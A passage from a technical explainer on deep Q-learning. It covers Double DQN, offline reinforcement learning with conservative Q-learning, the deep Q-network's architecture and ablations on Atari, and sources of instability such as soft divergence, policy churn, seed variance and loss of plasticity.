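Scores rose in 30 games, fell in 18 and stayed at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of these changes are small, and the scale exaggerates others. In Double Dunk, the human and random scores are only about 3 points apart, so a gain of 12 points looks enormous. The settings had also been tuned for the original method. Van Hasselt and colleagues got better results after tuning Double DQN, partly by copying the weights to the target network less often, because the two networks are identical immediately after each copy and the method is then ordinary Q-learning.

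The target network tends to share the current network's errors, even between the updates that copy the current network's weights into it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, therefore train two sets of estimates on different samples and use each set to evaluate the other's targets. The two sets share most of the network's layers. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher in 47 of 57 Atari games.

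### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that acts while it learns can correct some of its overestimates, because it tends to try the actions it overrates and the disappointing results lower its estimates. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from stored records, perhaps because trying new actions would be dangerous or expensive. The maximum still covers every action, including those that nobody tried in that state. If the network overestimates one of these untried actions, the target uses that estimate, and the records contain no result that would correct it. Adding more records of familiar actions may not correct it either.

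In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error. They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, using a relative of the deep Q-network in which a second network learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. One agent controlled the robot while a second agent learned from the same records without acting. The second agent performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. A large dataset with deliberately varied actions did not solve the problem. An agent trained on an expert's records quickly learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their value.

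Fujimoto and colleagues responded by limiting the agent to actions similar to those in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that an Atari version of this method did better than earlier algorithms, which had scored below the policy that collected the data.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the agent free to choose any action but lowered the estimates. Their method minimises

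$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

The last term is the usual squared error. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest estimates in each state, while the term subtracted from it pushes up the estimates for actions in the data. The weight α sets the strength of both effects. Estimates for untested actions fall, and the squared error keeps those for tested actions near their targets. Thrun and Schwartz had suggested something similar in 1993, adding artificial training examples with low values where data were sparse.

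If α is large enough, then with high probability the estimated value of the agent's policy is no higher than its true value. Kumar and colleagues proved this for lookup tables, linear functions and some networks, but not for deep networks in general. They tested it on three Hopper datasets, named after the skill of the policies that produced them. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value.

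| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | BEAR | Lowest of 20 estimates | Lowest of 2 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | 66 | 24,050 | 3.7 million |
| Mixed | −11 | 1,399 | 2,470 | 15 million |
| Medium | −7 | 4 | 885,000 | 26 trillion |

BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data. The last two columns come from training several sets of estimates and using the lowest. This is a common defence against overestimation, but even 20 sets were not enough. In another test, Kumar and colleagues used 1 per cent of the records from a deep Q-network's training on five Atari games. Conservative Q-learning scored higher than both rival methods in all five games. In Q\*bert it scored 14,012 points, while neither rival scored more than 384. With 10 per cent of the records, it scored highest in three of the five games.

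Most current methods still use one of these approaches. *SMAC* (2026) divides them into those that train the policy to stay near the data, those that restrict the actions used in targets, and those that lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Newer methods aim to be more selective. *RankQ* (2026) points out that the conservative penalty has no lower limit, so long training can push estimates far too low. It instead trains the estimates to rank actions, using random actions and actions from unrelated states for comparison. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) detects unfamiliar actions with diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from examples. An action that such a model reconstructs badly is probably unlike the data. The method then predicts where the action would lead and penalises it only if the predicted result is bad. The agent can therefore still improve on a weak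 dataset, but it depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes computing targets from actions whose estimates are less uncertain. The method requires a reliable measure of uncertainty, and Kumar and colleagues had found that earlier uncertainty-based methods generally performed poorly on fixed data.

### Forecasts for chosen actions

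An observer who reads the agent's estimate for the action it is about to take will overestimate that action's value by 1.54 on average, even though the estimate for each of the ten worthless actions is correct on average. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, which is the estimate most likely to contain a large positive error, so an agent's value estimates are least reliable for the actions it chooses.

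Running the policy and measuring its rewards, as in the Atari experiments, gives a forecast without this bias. But a developer working from a fixed dataset may have chosen offline learning to avoid running an untested policy. The developer can then use a conservative estimate as a low-end figure for the reward, though for deep networks the support for this is mainly experimental.

The agent's training records are also a poor guide to what it will do. In the Hopper experiment with expert data, someone predicting from those records would have expected the agent to act like the expert, but it soon stopped doing so.

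## How the deep Q-network works and what it achieved

The deep Q-network learned to play dozens of Atari games, even though it combines all three elements of the deadly triad and its targets contain the maximum that inflates value estimates. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained it on 49 games with the same network design and settings. Parr recalls in *DQN and Atari Games* (2025) that attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success had often failed over the previous 20 years, and that researchers had largely retreated to linear functions of carefully chosen features.

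### From the screen to an action

An Atari 2600 console draws 60 colour pictures a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Some objects appear only in every other picture, so the program combines each picture with the one before it, keeping the higher value of each pixel. It then discards the colour, shrinks the result to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four of these pictures. The network therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

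The network receives a stack of four pictures because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving and so violates the Markov assumption. Parr calls this a partial solution. The agent receives a picture and chooses an action only on every fourth frame, repeating its last action in between. It chooses an action 15 times a second, and its four pictures span about a fifth of a second. An earlier event cannot affect its choice unless it has left a trace on the screen.

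The first three layers of the network are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter responds wherever a certain pattern appears. The same weights apply everywhere, so the network does not have to learn to detect a ball separately in each part of the screen.

| Layer | Contents | Numbers it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four grey pictures | 28,224 |
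| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 by 8, moved 4 pixels at a time | 12,800 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 by 4, moved 2 at a time | 5,184 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 by 3, moved 1 at a time | 3,136 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each using all 3,136 numbers | 512 |
| Output | One unit for each action | 4 to 18 |

Every layer except the last replaces negative results with 0. The network has about 1.7 million weights, and roughly 95 per cent of them lead into the 512 units.

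Each output of the deep Q-network is the estimated value of one action, so one run is enough to find the best action. Some earlier networks took the action as an extra input and had to be run once for each action, which meant 18 runs if there were 18 actions.

### The training loop

Write *w* for the current weights and *w*⁻ for the older copy that forms the target network. Training tries to reduce this loss:

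$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w^-) - Q(s,a;w)\big)^2\Big]$$

D is the replay memory, and the expectation is over transitions drawn from it with equal probability. Inside the square is the temporal-difference error of Q-learning, except that the maximum comes from the older weights. The program repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a random action with probability epsilon, and otherwise the action with the highest output.
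2. Carry out the action in the game, and observe the reward and the next picture.
3. Store the state, action, reward and next state in the replay memory, overwriting the oldest entry if the memory is full.
4. Draw 32 stored transitions at random.
5. Compute a target for each. If the episode ended there, the target is the reward alone. Otherwise it is the reward plus gamma times the target network's highest output for the next state.
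6. Change the current weights slightly by gradient descent, so that the 32 estimates move towards their targets.
7. After every C updates, copy the current weights into the target network.

The reward is the change in the game's score, which the program limits to the range −1 to 1 during training. In games that count lives, losing a life ends the training episode, so the agent learns as if no reward could follow.

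Epsilon falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there. Training lasts 50 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, since the agent receives only every fourth frame. The replay memory holds the latest million frames, or about 18 hours of play, which is 2 per cent of a full training run.

Gamma is 0.99, but it applies 15 times a second, so the discount compounds quickly. A reward 100 actions away, or less than seven seconds, counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one a minute away counts for about 0.01 per cent.

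### What replay is meant to cure

Consecutive moments of a game are very similar, so a network that trained on them in order would receive one run of nearly identical examples after another. Drawing at random from the memory mixes different parts of the game in every batch, which makes the updates less erratic. It also lets the program use each transition more than once.

Mnih and colleagues also wanted to break a feedback loop between the estimates and the data. If the agent rates moving left highest, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen. If a small update then makes moving right look better, the experience switches to the right side. This loop can trap the weights at a poor solution or make them diverge. The replay memory helps because it holds experience from many earlier versions of the policy, so its contents change much more slowly than the policy does.

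Replay requires the agent to learn off-policy, because the stored actions come from policies it no longer follows. Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning for this reason. Off-policy learning is one member of the deadly triad, so replay introduces one cause of instability while removing others.

The memory is also crude. It samples all transitions with equal probability, even those the network has nothing left to learn from, and it discards each one after a million frames, including rare successes. Mnih and colleagues suggested sampling informative transitions more often, which later researchers did.

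### What the target network and error clipping are meant to cure

Two screens a fifteenth of a second apart are almost identical inputs to the network, so updating its value estimates for the first usually changes those for the second, which set the target. Computing targets from an older copy of the network delays this effect. The targets stay fixed until the copy is replaced, so until then training is an ordinary fitting problem.

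The delay can slow divergence without preventing it. If the program again updates only the first state in the two-state example with estimates w and 2w, w moves towards 1.8 times its value at the last copy and levels off there until the next. With the same starting weight and learning rate as before, w reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates without a target network, 66 if the program copies the weight every 10 updates, and 1.8 if it copies every 100. Even with copies every 100 updates, w grows by a factor of 1.8 from each copy to the next, so it reaches 357 after 1,000 updates and continues to grow.

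Updating each state as often as the agent visits it still prevents divergence here. A memory filled with complete episodes contains about 20 visits to the second state for every visit to the first. If the program fits the weight fully to such a memory before each copy, each round multiplies w by about 0.87, so w shrinks toward 0. If the memory contained the two states equally often, each round would multiply w by 1.04, and w would diverge. Replay helps because uniform draws from the agent's own experience roughly preserve the proportions in which it visited the states, although the agent made those visits under past policies.

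Error clipping limits the temporal-difference error to between −1 and 1 before it is used to update the weights. An error of 10 then changes the weights no more than an error of 1 would, which limits the effect of a single bad target. Mnih and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

Clipping also changes what the network learns when outcomes are random. Suppose the target for some action is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the rest of the time, so the correct estimate is the average, 1. Clipping reduces the error for the target of 10 to just 1. The upward and downward updates to the estimate x then balance when 0.9x = 0.1, so it settles near 0.11. Atari games contain little randomness, which probably limits the harm there, but clipping would undervalue rare large successes in more random tasks.

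### How often to refresh the target network

A designer has to choose C, the number of updates between copies. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse this choice for a table of values. They treat everything between two copies as one approximate sweep of value iteration. If E is the largest error in the table at the nth copy, and u is the average inaccuracy of the sweep that follows, then on average

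$$E_{n+1} \le \gamma E_n + u_n$$

Early in training E is large and even an inaccurate sweep reduces it, so frequent copies save time. Later the inaccuracy of the sweeps matters more. If that inaccuracy never shrank, the bound would level off at u/(1 − γ), or 100u when γ is 0.99. The program therefore needs longer and longer intervals between copies, to average out more of the noise before each one.

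Weissmann and colleagues prove that the best interval between copies grows by a factor of about γ^(−2/3) with each copy. At γ = 0.99, it would double roughly every 100 copies. The best fixed interval needs more experience than the growing one to reach the same accuracy, but only by a logarithmic factor. They also ran Q-learning on a small grid and a deep Q-network on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Training with short fixed intervals sometimes failed entirely. With medium ones it progressed quickly and then stopped improving, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. Lengthening the interval during training allowed runs that began with a short one to recover.

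That proof covers a table, which has no shared weights, so it does not address the kind of divergence in the w and 2w example. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) shows that, with linear features, all sufficiently long intervals between target updates lead to convergence if the learning rate is small enough and if fully refitting the weights to each new set of targets would be stable under any sequence of greedy policies. The two-state example fails the stability condition under equal sampling, because a full refit multiplies w by 1.04.

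Copying the weights to the target network less often can do harm, because a long interval between copies approaches a full refit. In one of Lee and Lim's tasks, ordinary Q-learning converges but a full refit diverges, so a long interval would cause divergence.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, had earlier proved that linear Q-learning converges with a target network that moves gradually. They had to limit the size of the weights and add a penalty that pulls them towards 0, so the method converges to a somewhat different answer. Nobody knew then whether the method converged without these additions.

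For neural networks, designers still find the interval between copies by trial and error. Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, compared intervals of 1, 10, 100, 200 and 500 updates on CartPole, a simple balancing task, and 10 worked best. For Pendulum, another small control task, they settled on 500. They proposed replacing the copies with a second network that continuously learns to match the first. On average, this did about as well as the deep Q-network and depended slightly less on its settings, but it often collapsed after a fast start.

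### The precursors

Mnih and colleagues took experience replay from Long-Ji Lin, who described it in a 1993 report on robots that learn with neural networks. Martin Riedmiller's neural fitted Q iteration already held its targets fixed during each round of fitting, but it retrains the network from scratch hundreds of times, which is too slow for a large network. Parr describes both replay and the target network as steps towards Riedmiller's method with less computation.

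Lange and Riedmiller had also built a system that learned from images by 2010. They first trained one network to compress the images, then learned values from the compressed images. Such compression does not use the reward, so it could lose a small but important object, such as a ball. In the deep Q-network, errors in the value estimates train every layer, including the filters that process the image. Mnih and colleagues call this end-to-end learning.

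DeepMind presented a first version at a workshop in 2013. It had convolutional layers and replay, and it played seven games. The 2015 version added the target network and error clipping, used a larger network, and played 49 games.

### Switching the parts off

To find out how much replay and the target network contributed, Mnih and colleagues trained agents with each of them on or off. These agents trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, at three learning rates. The researchers tested each agent every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score. David Silver, one of the paper's authors, gave the rounded results in slides for ICLR (2015), a machine learning conference:

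| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made a larger difference than the target network in four of the five games. In Breakout, replay alone raised the score about 80-fold, and adding the target network raised it by another third. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) calls replay critical to the agent's success. In Seaquest, the exception, the target network alone did better than replay alone, and the two together scored about three times as much as either.

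The highest of 40 test results probably overstates an agent's performance, just as the highest of many noisy value estimates is usually too high. This affects all four versions, so it cannot explain a rise from 3 to 317, but it makes smaller differences less certain, such as the one between 826 and 1,089 in Space Invaders. The researchers also chose their general settings through an informal search on five games, three of which are in the table. If those settings suited the complete agent best, the reduced versions were at some disadvantage, which trying three learning rates would have partly offset.

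In another test, Mnih and colleagues kept both devices but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, which had only raw pictures to work with, and the agent did worse. Other researchers later designed fixed features that describe patterns on the screen, and a linear function of those features scored competitively with the deep Q-network. Part of the deep network's advantage was therefore that it found useful features without a designer.

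### Scores on 49 games

The deep Q-network did better than the best earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games, even though some of those methods used extra knowledge about Atari games. Mnih and colleagues also compared it with a professional games tester, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100. The network scored above 75 in 29 games. Its best results were in Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout, and its worst were in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar.

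These scores come from 49 separate networks, each trained from scratch on one game. Hanna points out that the network trained on Breakout cannot play Pong. Only the learning method and its settings carried over between games. Together, the networks needed more than five years of simulated play.

The agent made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous underground building and has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An agent that explores by occasional random actions almost never completes the series. Until it does, every reward is 0, so Q-learning has nothing to pass back to earlier moves. Mnih and colleagues describe games that demand longer-term planning as a major challenge for all existing agents.

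### What "human-level" meant

The "human-level control" in the paper's title means a score of at least 75 on the scale above. The comparison depends on one professional tester and on the rules for the test.

The tester practised each game for around two hours and then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, without sound and without pausing or saving. The agent trained for 38 days per game, about 450 times as long, and then played 30 episodes with the same time limit. But the tester also had a lifetime of experience. Kumaran and Hassabis note that a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. The scores compare skill at one moment and provide little evidence of how fast either side learns. With more practice, the tester might have scored higher.

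The five-minute limit also favours players who score quickly, and it gives no credit for surviving longer. In Enduro, a racing game, the agents in the ablation tests had only a fifth of the training but played without the limit, and they scored higher than the fully trained agent did with it.

Atari games are also close to deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point lead to the same result. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider this in some ways a best case for Q-learning, because the rewards and next states contain no noise. It also complicates testing, because an agent could in principle score well by repeating a memorised sequence of actions without responding to the screen.

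Mnih and colleagues guarded against the agent memorising a fixed sequence of actions in two ways. They had it do nothing for a random period at the start of each episode, and they kept epsilon at 0.05 during the test. At 15 actions a second, the agent then made a random choice about every 1.3 seconds. A fixed sequence would soon stop matching what was happening in most games, so the agent must have learned to recover from small disturbances. The disturbances were mild, though, because each random action lasted a fifteenth of a second and many changed almost nothing.

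A later version of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software in which researchers run these games, offers a stricter test called sticky actions. With a fixed probability, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its latest choice. This randomness lasts throughout the game, so the agent has to respond to what actually happened. Scores from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

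### Reading the agent's estimates

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The trained agent digs a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind it and destroys many bricks. Mnih and colleagues call this the optimal strategy. The agent developed it during training, so an observer who had seen only its early games would not have expected it.

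In Breakout, the agent's value estimates rise before the ball breaks through the wall. They are about 17 while the agent is clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball breaks through, and above 23 once it is behind the wall. Digging the tunnel takes much longer than the few seconds over which a gamma of 0.99 gives rewards much weight, but every brick on the way also earns points. That probably explains how the agent could find a long plan in Breakout but not in Montezuma's Revenge.

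A sequence from Pong shows when the value estimates help predict the agent's next action. While the ball is far away, all actions have values near 0.7. The agent has time to correct any move, so the choice hardly matters, and a small change in the weights could alter which action has the highest value. As the ball gets closer, the value of moving up stays high and the value of moving down falls to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point. An observer reading the estimates then can be confident that the agent will move up. Once the agent has hit the ball past its opponent, all the values approach 1, the reward for the point.

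In both sequences, the estimates rise and fall at the right times, but this does not show that their level is right. Mnih and colleagues also tracked the average estimate over a fixed set of states during training, as a sign that learning was stable. Stable estimates can still be wrong, as the later Double DQN measurements on the same 49 games showed.

Predicting from past behaviour requires knowing which states count as similar, and the network's last hidden layer provides one way to compare them. For Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues plotted the layer's 512 numbers with t-SNE, a method that plots complicated data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together. Screens that look alike mostly ended up near each other, as did some that look different but have similar expected rewards. For example, the orange bunkers that protect the player matter little near the end of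 a level, and screens with different bunkers could lie close together. The agent also gave high values both to a screen full of enemies and to one that was nearly empty, because clearing the last few enemies brings a new full screen.

The researchers then added states from half an hour of human play to the plot, and these overlapped with the states from the agent's own games. They took this as evidence that what the network had learned extends to situations that other players create. The overlap makes this plausible, but a plot of the network's internal numbers does not show whether the agent's value estimates or actions in those situations are good.

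### Later Atari agents

Researchers soon improved almost every part of the deep Q-network. Prioritised replay reuses transitions more often when the network has more to learn from them. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) splits the last part of the network into two streams, one for the value of the state and one for how much better or worse each action is. In a driving game, the value stream learned to attend to the road, while the action stream attended only when cars were immediately ahead. Combined with prioritised replay, this design set a new record across 57 games.

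*Rainbow* (2017) combined six such extensions. Besides those two and Double DQN, it used targets that include several actual rewards, estimates of the whole distribution of returns, and exploration through random noise in the weights. It achieved the best results of its time, both in final scores and in the amount of experience it needed. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the standard human score in all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge. According to Parr, the most popular method in deep reinforcement learning by autumn 2025 was proximal policy optimisation, which trains a policy directly and uses value estimates to support it. Parr adds that the changes since TD-Gammon have not produced guarantees of stability or performance.

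## Instability that remains in deep Q-networks

No theorem guarantees that a deep Q-network's estimates will stay bounded, so researchers must test how often they do. In their 2018 study of the deadly triad, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network with 336 combinations of settings, running each combination three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which was long enough to observe how the estimates develop but too short to reach the best scores.

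### Soft divergence

With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and gamma at 0.99, no true value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues call it soft divergence when an estimate exceeds this bound. The test is lenient because true values in these games are usually far below 100, so an estimate of 90 could be badly wrong without counting as soft divergence.

No run diverged without limit. Estimates often climbed past a million, but they typically fell below 100 again later.

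The frequency of soft divergence depended on which network chose the next action in the target and which one evaluated it. Plain Q-learning uses the current network for both, and 61 per cent of its runs passed the bound. Inverse double Q-learning chooses the action with the target network and evaluates it with the current network. This reduces overestimation but still lets the targets change with every update, and 33 per cent of runs passed the bound. Double Q-learning evaluates the action with the target network, and about 10 per cent of its runs passed the bound. Overestimation and moving targets therefore both contribute to soft divergence.

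Other settings also had large effects on plain Q-learning:

| Setting | Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rewards in each target | from 1 to 10 | from 94% to 21% |
| Network size | from small to larger | from 53% to 67% |
| Prioritised replay | from none to heavy | from 52% to 77% |

A target that uses ten actual rewards multiplies the estimate that follows them by 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so less of any error in that estimate carries over. Heavy prioritisation makes the training data less like the agent's own experience, and it raised the share of runs that diverged even for double Q-learning, from 2 to 23 per cent. The result for network size contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that larger networks would behave more like a table and diverge less.

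Runs without soft divergence usually scored higher, but this doesn't show that divergence lowered the scores, because a setting can affect both. Ten-step targets, for example, which include ten actual rewards, also let a reward affect the estimates for earlier states sooner. Some plain Q-learning runs had estimates of around 1,000 and still scored fairly well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions roughly correctly, as TD-Gammon's did. The best scores came from larger networks, even though these diverged more often under plain Q-learning. The best single combination used plain Q-learning with ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay. A designer who ruled out plain Q-learning because it was the least stable update rule would have missed this combination.

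### When a deep update contracts

The convergence proofs for tables rely on each update shrinking the largest error on average. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, ask when an update to a network does the same. For a small learning rate η, the average update changes the list of all action values, Q, approximately as follows:

$$Q' \approx Q + \eta\, K D\, (\mathcal{T}Q - Q)$$

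Here 𝒯Q is the list of targets, and D contains each state-action pair's share ρ of the training data. The entry K_ij measures how far training on pair j moves the estimate for pair i. In a table, K_ij is 0 whenever i and j differ. The three members of the deadly triad each have a term, with K for function approximation, D for off-policy data and 𝒯Q for bootstrapping.

If K stays constant and the learning rate is small enough, the update is a contraction whenever every pair i satisfies

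$$\rho_i\,K_{ii} \;\ge\; \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_j\,|K_{ij}|$$

At a gamma of 0.99, the proof requires that training on a pair affect its own estimate at least 199 times as strongly as training on all the other pairs together. Achiam and colleagues call this condition "extremely restrictive". A network that fails it may still be stable. The two-state example with estimates w and 2w fails it however often each state appears in the data, yet w shrinks if the program updates each state as often as the agent visits it. The proof also does not cover changes in K during training, which occur in a deep network.

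The analysis is more useful for explaining how divergence starts. Suppose the data lack a particular action in a particular state, and training on other state-action pairs raises the estimate for the missing pair. Bootstrapping copies the increase into the targets for earlier states, and training on those targets raises the estimate again. Achiam and colleagues measured K in newly initialised networks and found that the spillover between pairs grew with the number of layers but had no clear relation to their width. The larger networks in the Atari study had wider layers rather than more layers, which may partly explain why they were no more stable.

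Achiam and colleagues also designed an update that cancels the spillover within each batch. It used no target network and performed about as well as leading methods on five simulated robot tasks. But it was more than 50 per cent slower than one of those methods, and it occasionally diverged when the network used the same kind of units as the deep Q-network. A lower learning rate stopped the divergence but reduced performance somewhat.

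The temporal-difference error is also harder to interpret in a network than in a table, where the estimate moves by exactly the error times the learning rate. In the two-state example, an update at the second state moves its estimate four times that far. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) compared these two quantities in a deep Q-network learning Breakout. The gap between them was larger in a network with 6.7 million weights than in one with 0.4 million, but it narrowed as learning settled.

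### Policy churn

An agent's greedy actions can keep changing even when its score is steady. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared networks with copies from one update earlier, on states drawn from the replay memory. In Double DQN, a single update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9 per cent of states across 15 Atari games. In R2D2, a larger agent with a different network, optimiser and batch size, the figure was about 6 per cent. Late in training, each update still changed about 5 per cent of greedy actions, even in Pong, where the agent already played about as well as possible.

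These changes happen faster than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in a tenth of all states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. Over a training run of ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

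Suppose a network estimates the values of two actions in some state at 0.70 and 0.69. An update on 32 unrelated transitions changes the shared weights, and the estimates become 0.71 and 0.72. The greedy action changes from the first to the second, although neither estimate moved by more than 0.03 and the agent learned nothing about that state.

Schaul and colleagues tested several other explanations for churn. It persisted when they trained on a fixed distribution of data from a good policy, and when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It dropped sharply when they trained a linear function in place of the deep network. They concluded that the most likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. By contrast, the agent with two doors chatters because its single weight cannot represent both values correctly. Deeper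 and wider networks churned more, even though they can represent more functions.

Advantage learning reduces churn by lowering the estimates of actions other than the best, which widens the gap that an update must close to change the agent's choice. An older copy of the network can also choose the agent's actions. However, churn gives the agent varied experience. Double DQN learned well in many games with epsilon at 0 after the start of training. When the target network also chose the actions, so that behaviour changed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. A copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit of churn, so useful exploration needs far less churn than training produces.

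### Differences between random seeds

Training also depends on the random seed, a number that sets the starting state of the program's random number generator and so affects, for example, the initial weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the scores in each. The two resulting learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although the training method was the same.

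Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a large gap in one split shows that such gaps are possible, but not how often they occur. The runs used TRPO, which adjusts a policy directly and is not a form of Q-learning. But *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) also reports high variance between five-run averages for DDPG, a relative of the deep Q-network that uses a separate network to choose actions. Henderson and colleagues report a mean DDPG score of 1,632 on the hopping robot, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 607 to 2,370.

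Results also depend on how the algorithm is coded. With the same network design, three implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the running robot. A name such as TRPO or deep Q-network therefore does not specify the training procedure precisely enough to predict its result.

Researchers can measure this variation by training with more seeds, but this does not make the agents more alike. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some published code included a search for the best seed, which would overstate what a new run is likely to achieve. *Let's Play Again* (2019) adds that a single trained Atari agent's performance can also vary, and that researchers who choose their training seeds carefully do not always report this variation as carefully.

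### Losing the ability to learn

Early training can also leave a network unable to benefit from later experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose actions. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 transitions, updated the networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then trained as usual. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

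In another test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but a new agent that started with the first agent's replay memory learned quickly, so the later experience did not cause the poor performance. Two agents can therefore learn from the same records and end up with very different policies, because one has already fitted its weights to earlier data.

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to periodically reset the last layers of the network to random values, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the replay memory. On 26 Atari games with little training data, resetting raised a leading agent's score from 0.38 to 0.48 of the human level, averaged over the middle half of the results. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.36 to 0.39 and 0.46 to 0.51, do not overlap. On simulated robots, soft actor-critic improved from 501 to 656 points, but the intervals overlap.

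Resets also rescued runs in which value estimates had diverged. In the Atari study, inflated estimates usually came back down on their own, but Nikishin and colleagues found that estimates on robot tasks could stay inflated for hundreds of thousands of steps. Each reset temporarily lowers performance, so resets suit agents training in a simulator better than agents already in use.

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) began by measuring it outside reinforcement learning. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. In the early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, or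 worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

They then trained a simulated ant to walk with proximal policy optimisation. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the agent adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, its average performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most units in the network had stopped responding. Nobody would have predicted the collapse from the first three million steps, when the agent was improving.

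Penalizing large weights helped, and so did continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units at every step. Neither experiment by Dohare and colleagues used a deep Q-network, so the size and timing of the collapse may be different in one.

### Training without replay or a target network

Recent work suggests that layer normalisation, a simple change to the network, removes much of the instability in the value estimates. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove that with layer normalisation, temporal-difference learning can converge with a nonlinear network and off-policy data, without replay or a target network.

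The two-state example helps to explain why. Let a be the feature of the current state and b the feature of the next, so that the estimates are aw and bw. With no rewards, an update changes w by

$$\eta\,(\gamma a b - a^2)\,w$$

In the example, a is 1 and b is 2, so when γ is 0.9 the bracket is 0.8 and w grows. Normalisation limits the overall size of the features. If b cannot exceed 1, the bracket is at most γ²/4, or about 0.2, whatever a is and however often the program samples each state. A penalty that pulls w towards 0 slightly more strongly than that makes w shrink. Gallici and colleagues extend this argument to networks with a sufficiently wide normalised layer, and show that the instability due to nonlinearity fades as the layer gets wider.

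Gallici and colleagues' theorem assumes shrinking learning rates, bounded weights and samples from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's data change as it learns. The theorem also does not imply that the estimates converge to the true values. The penalty can pull the estimates away from those values, so they advise using it sparingly. In their experiments, only Baird's example needed the penalty, and even there normalisation provided most of the stability.

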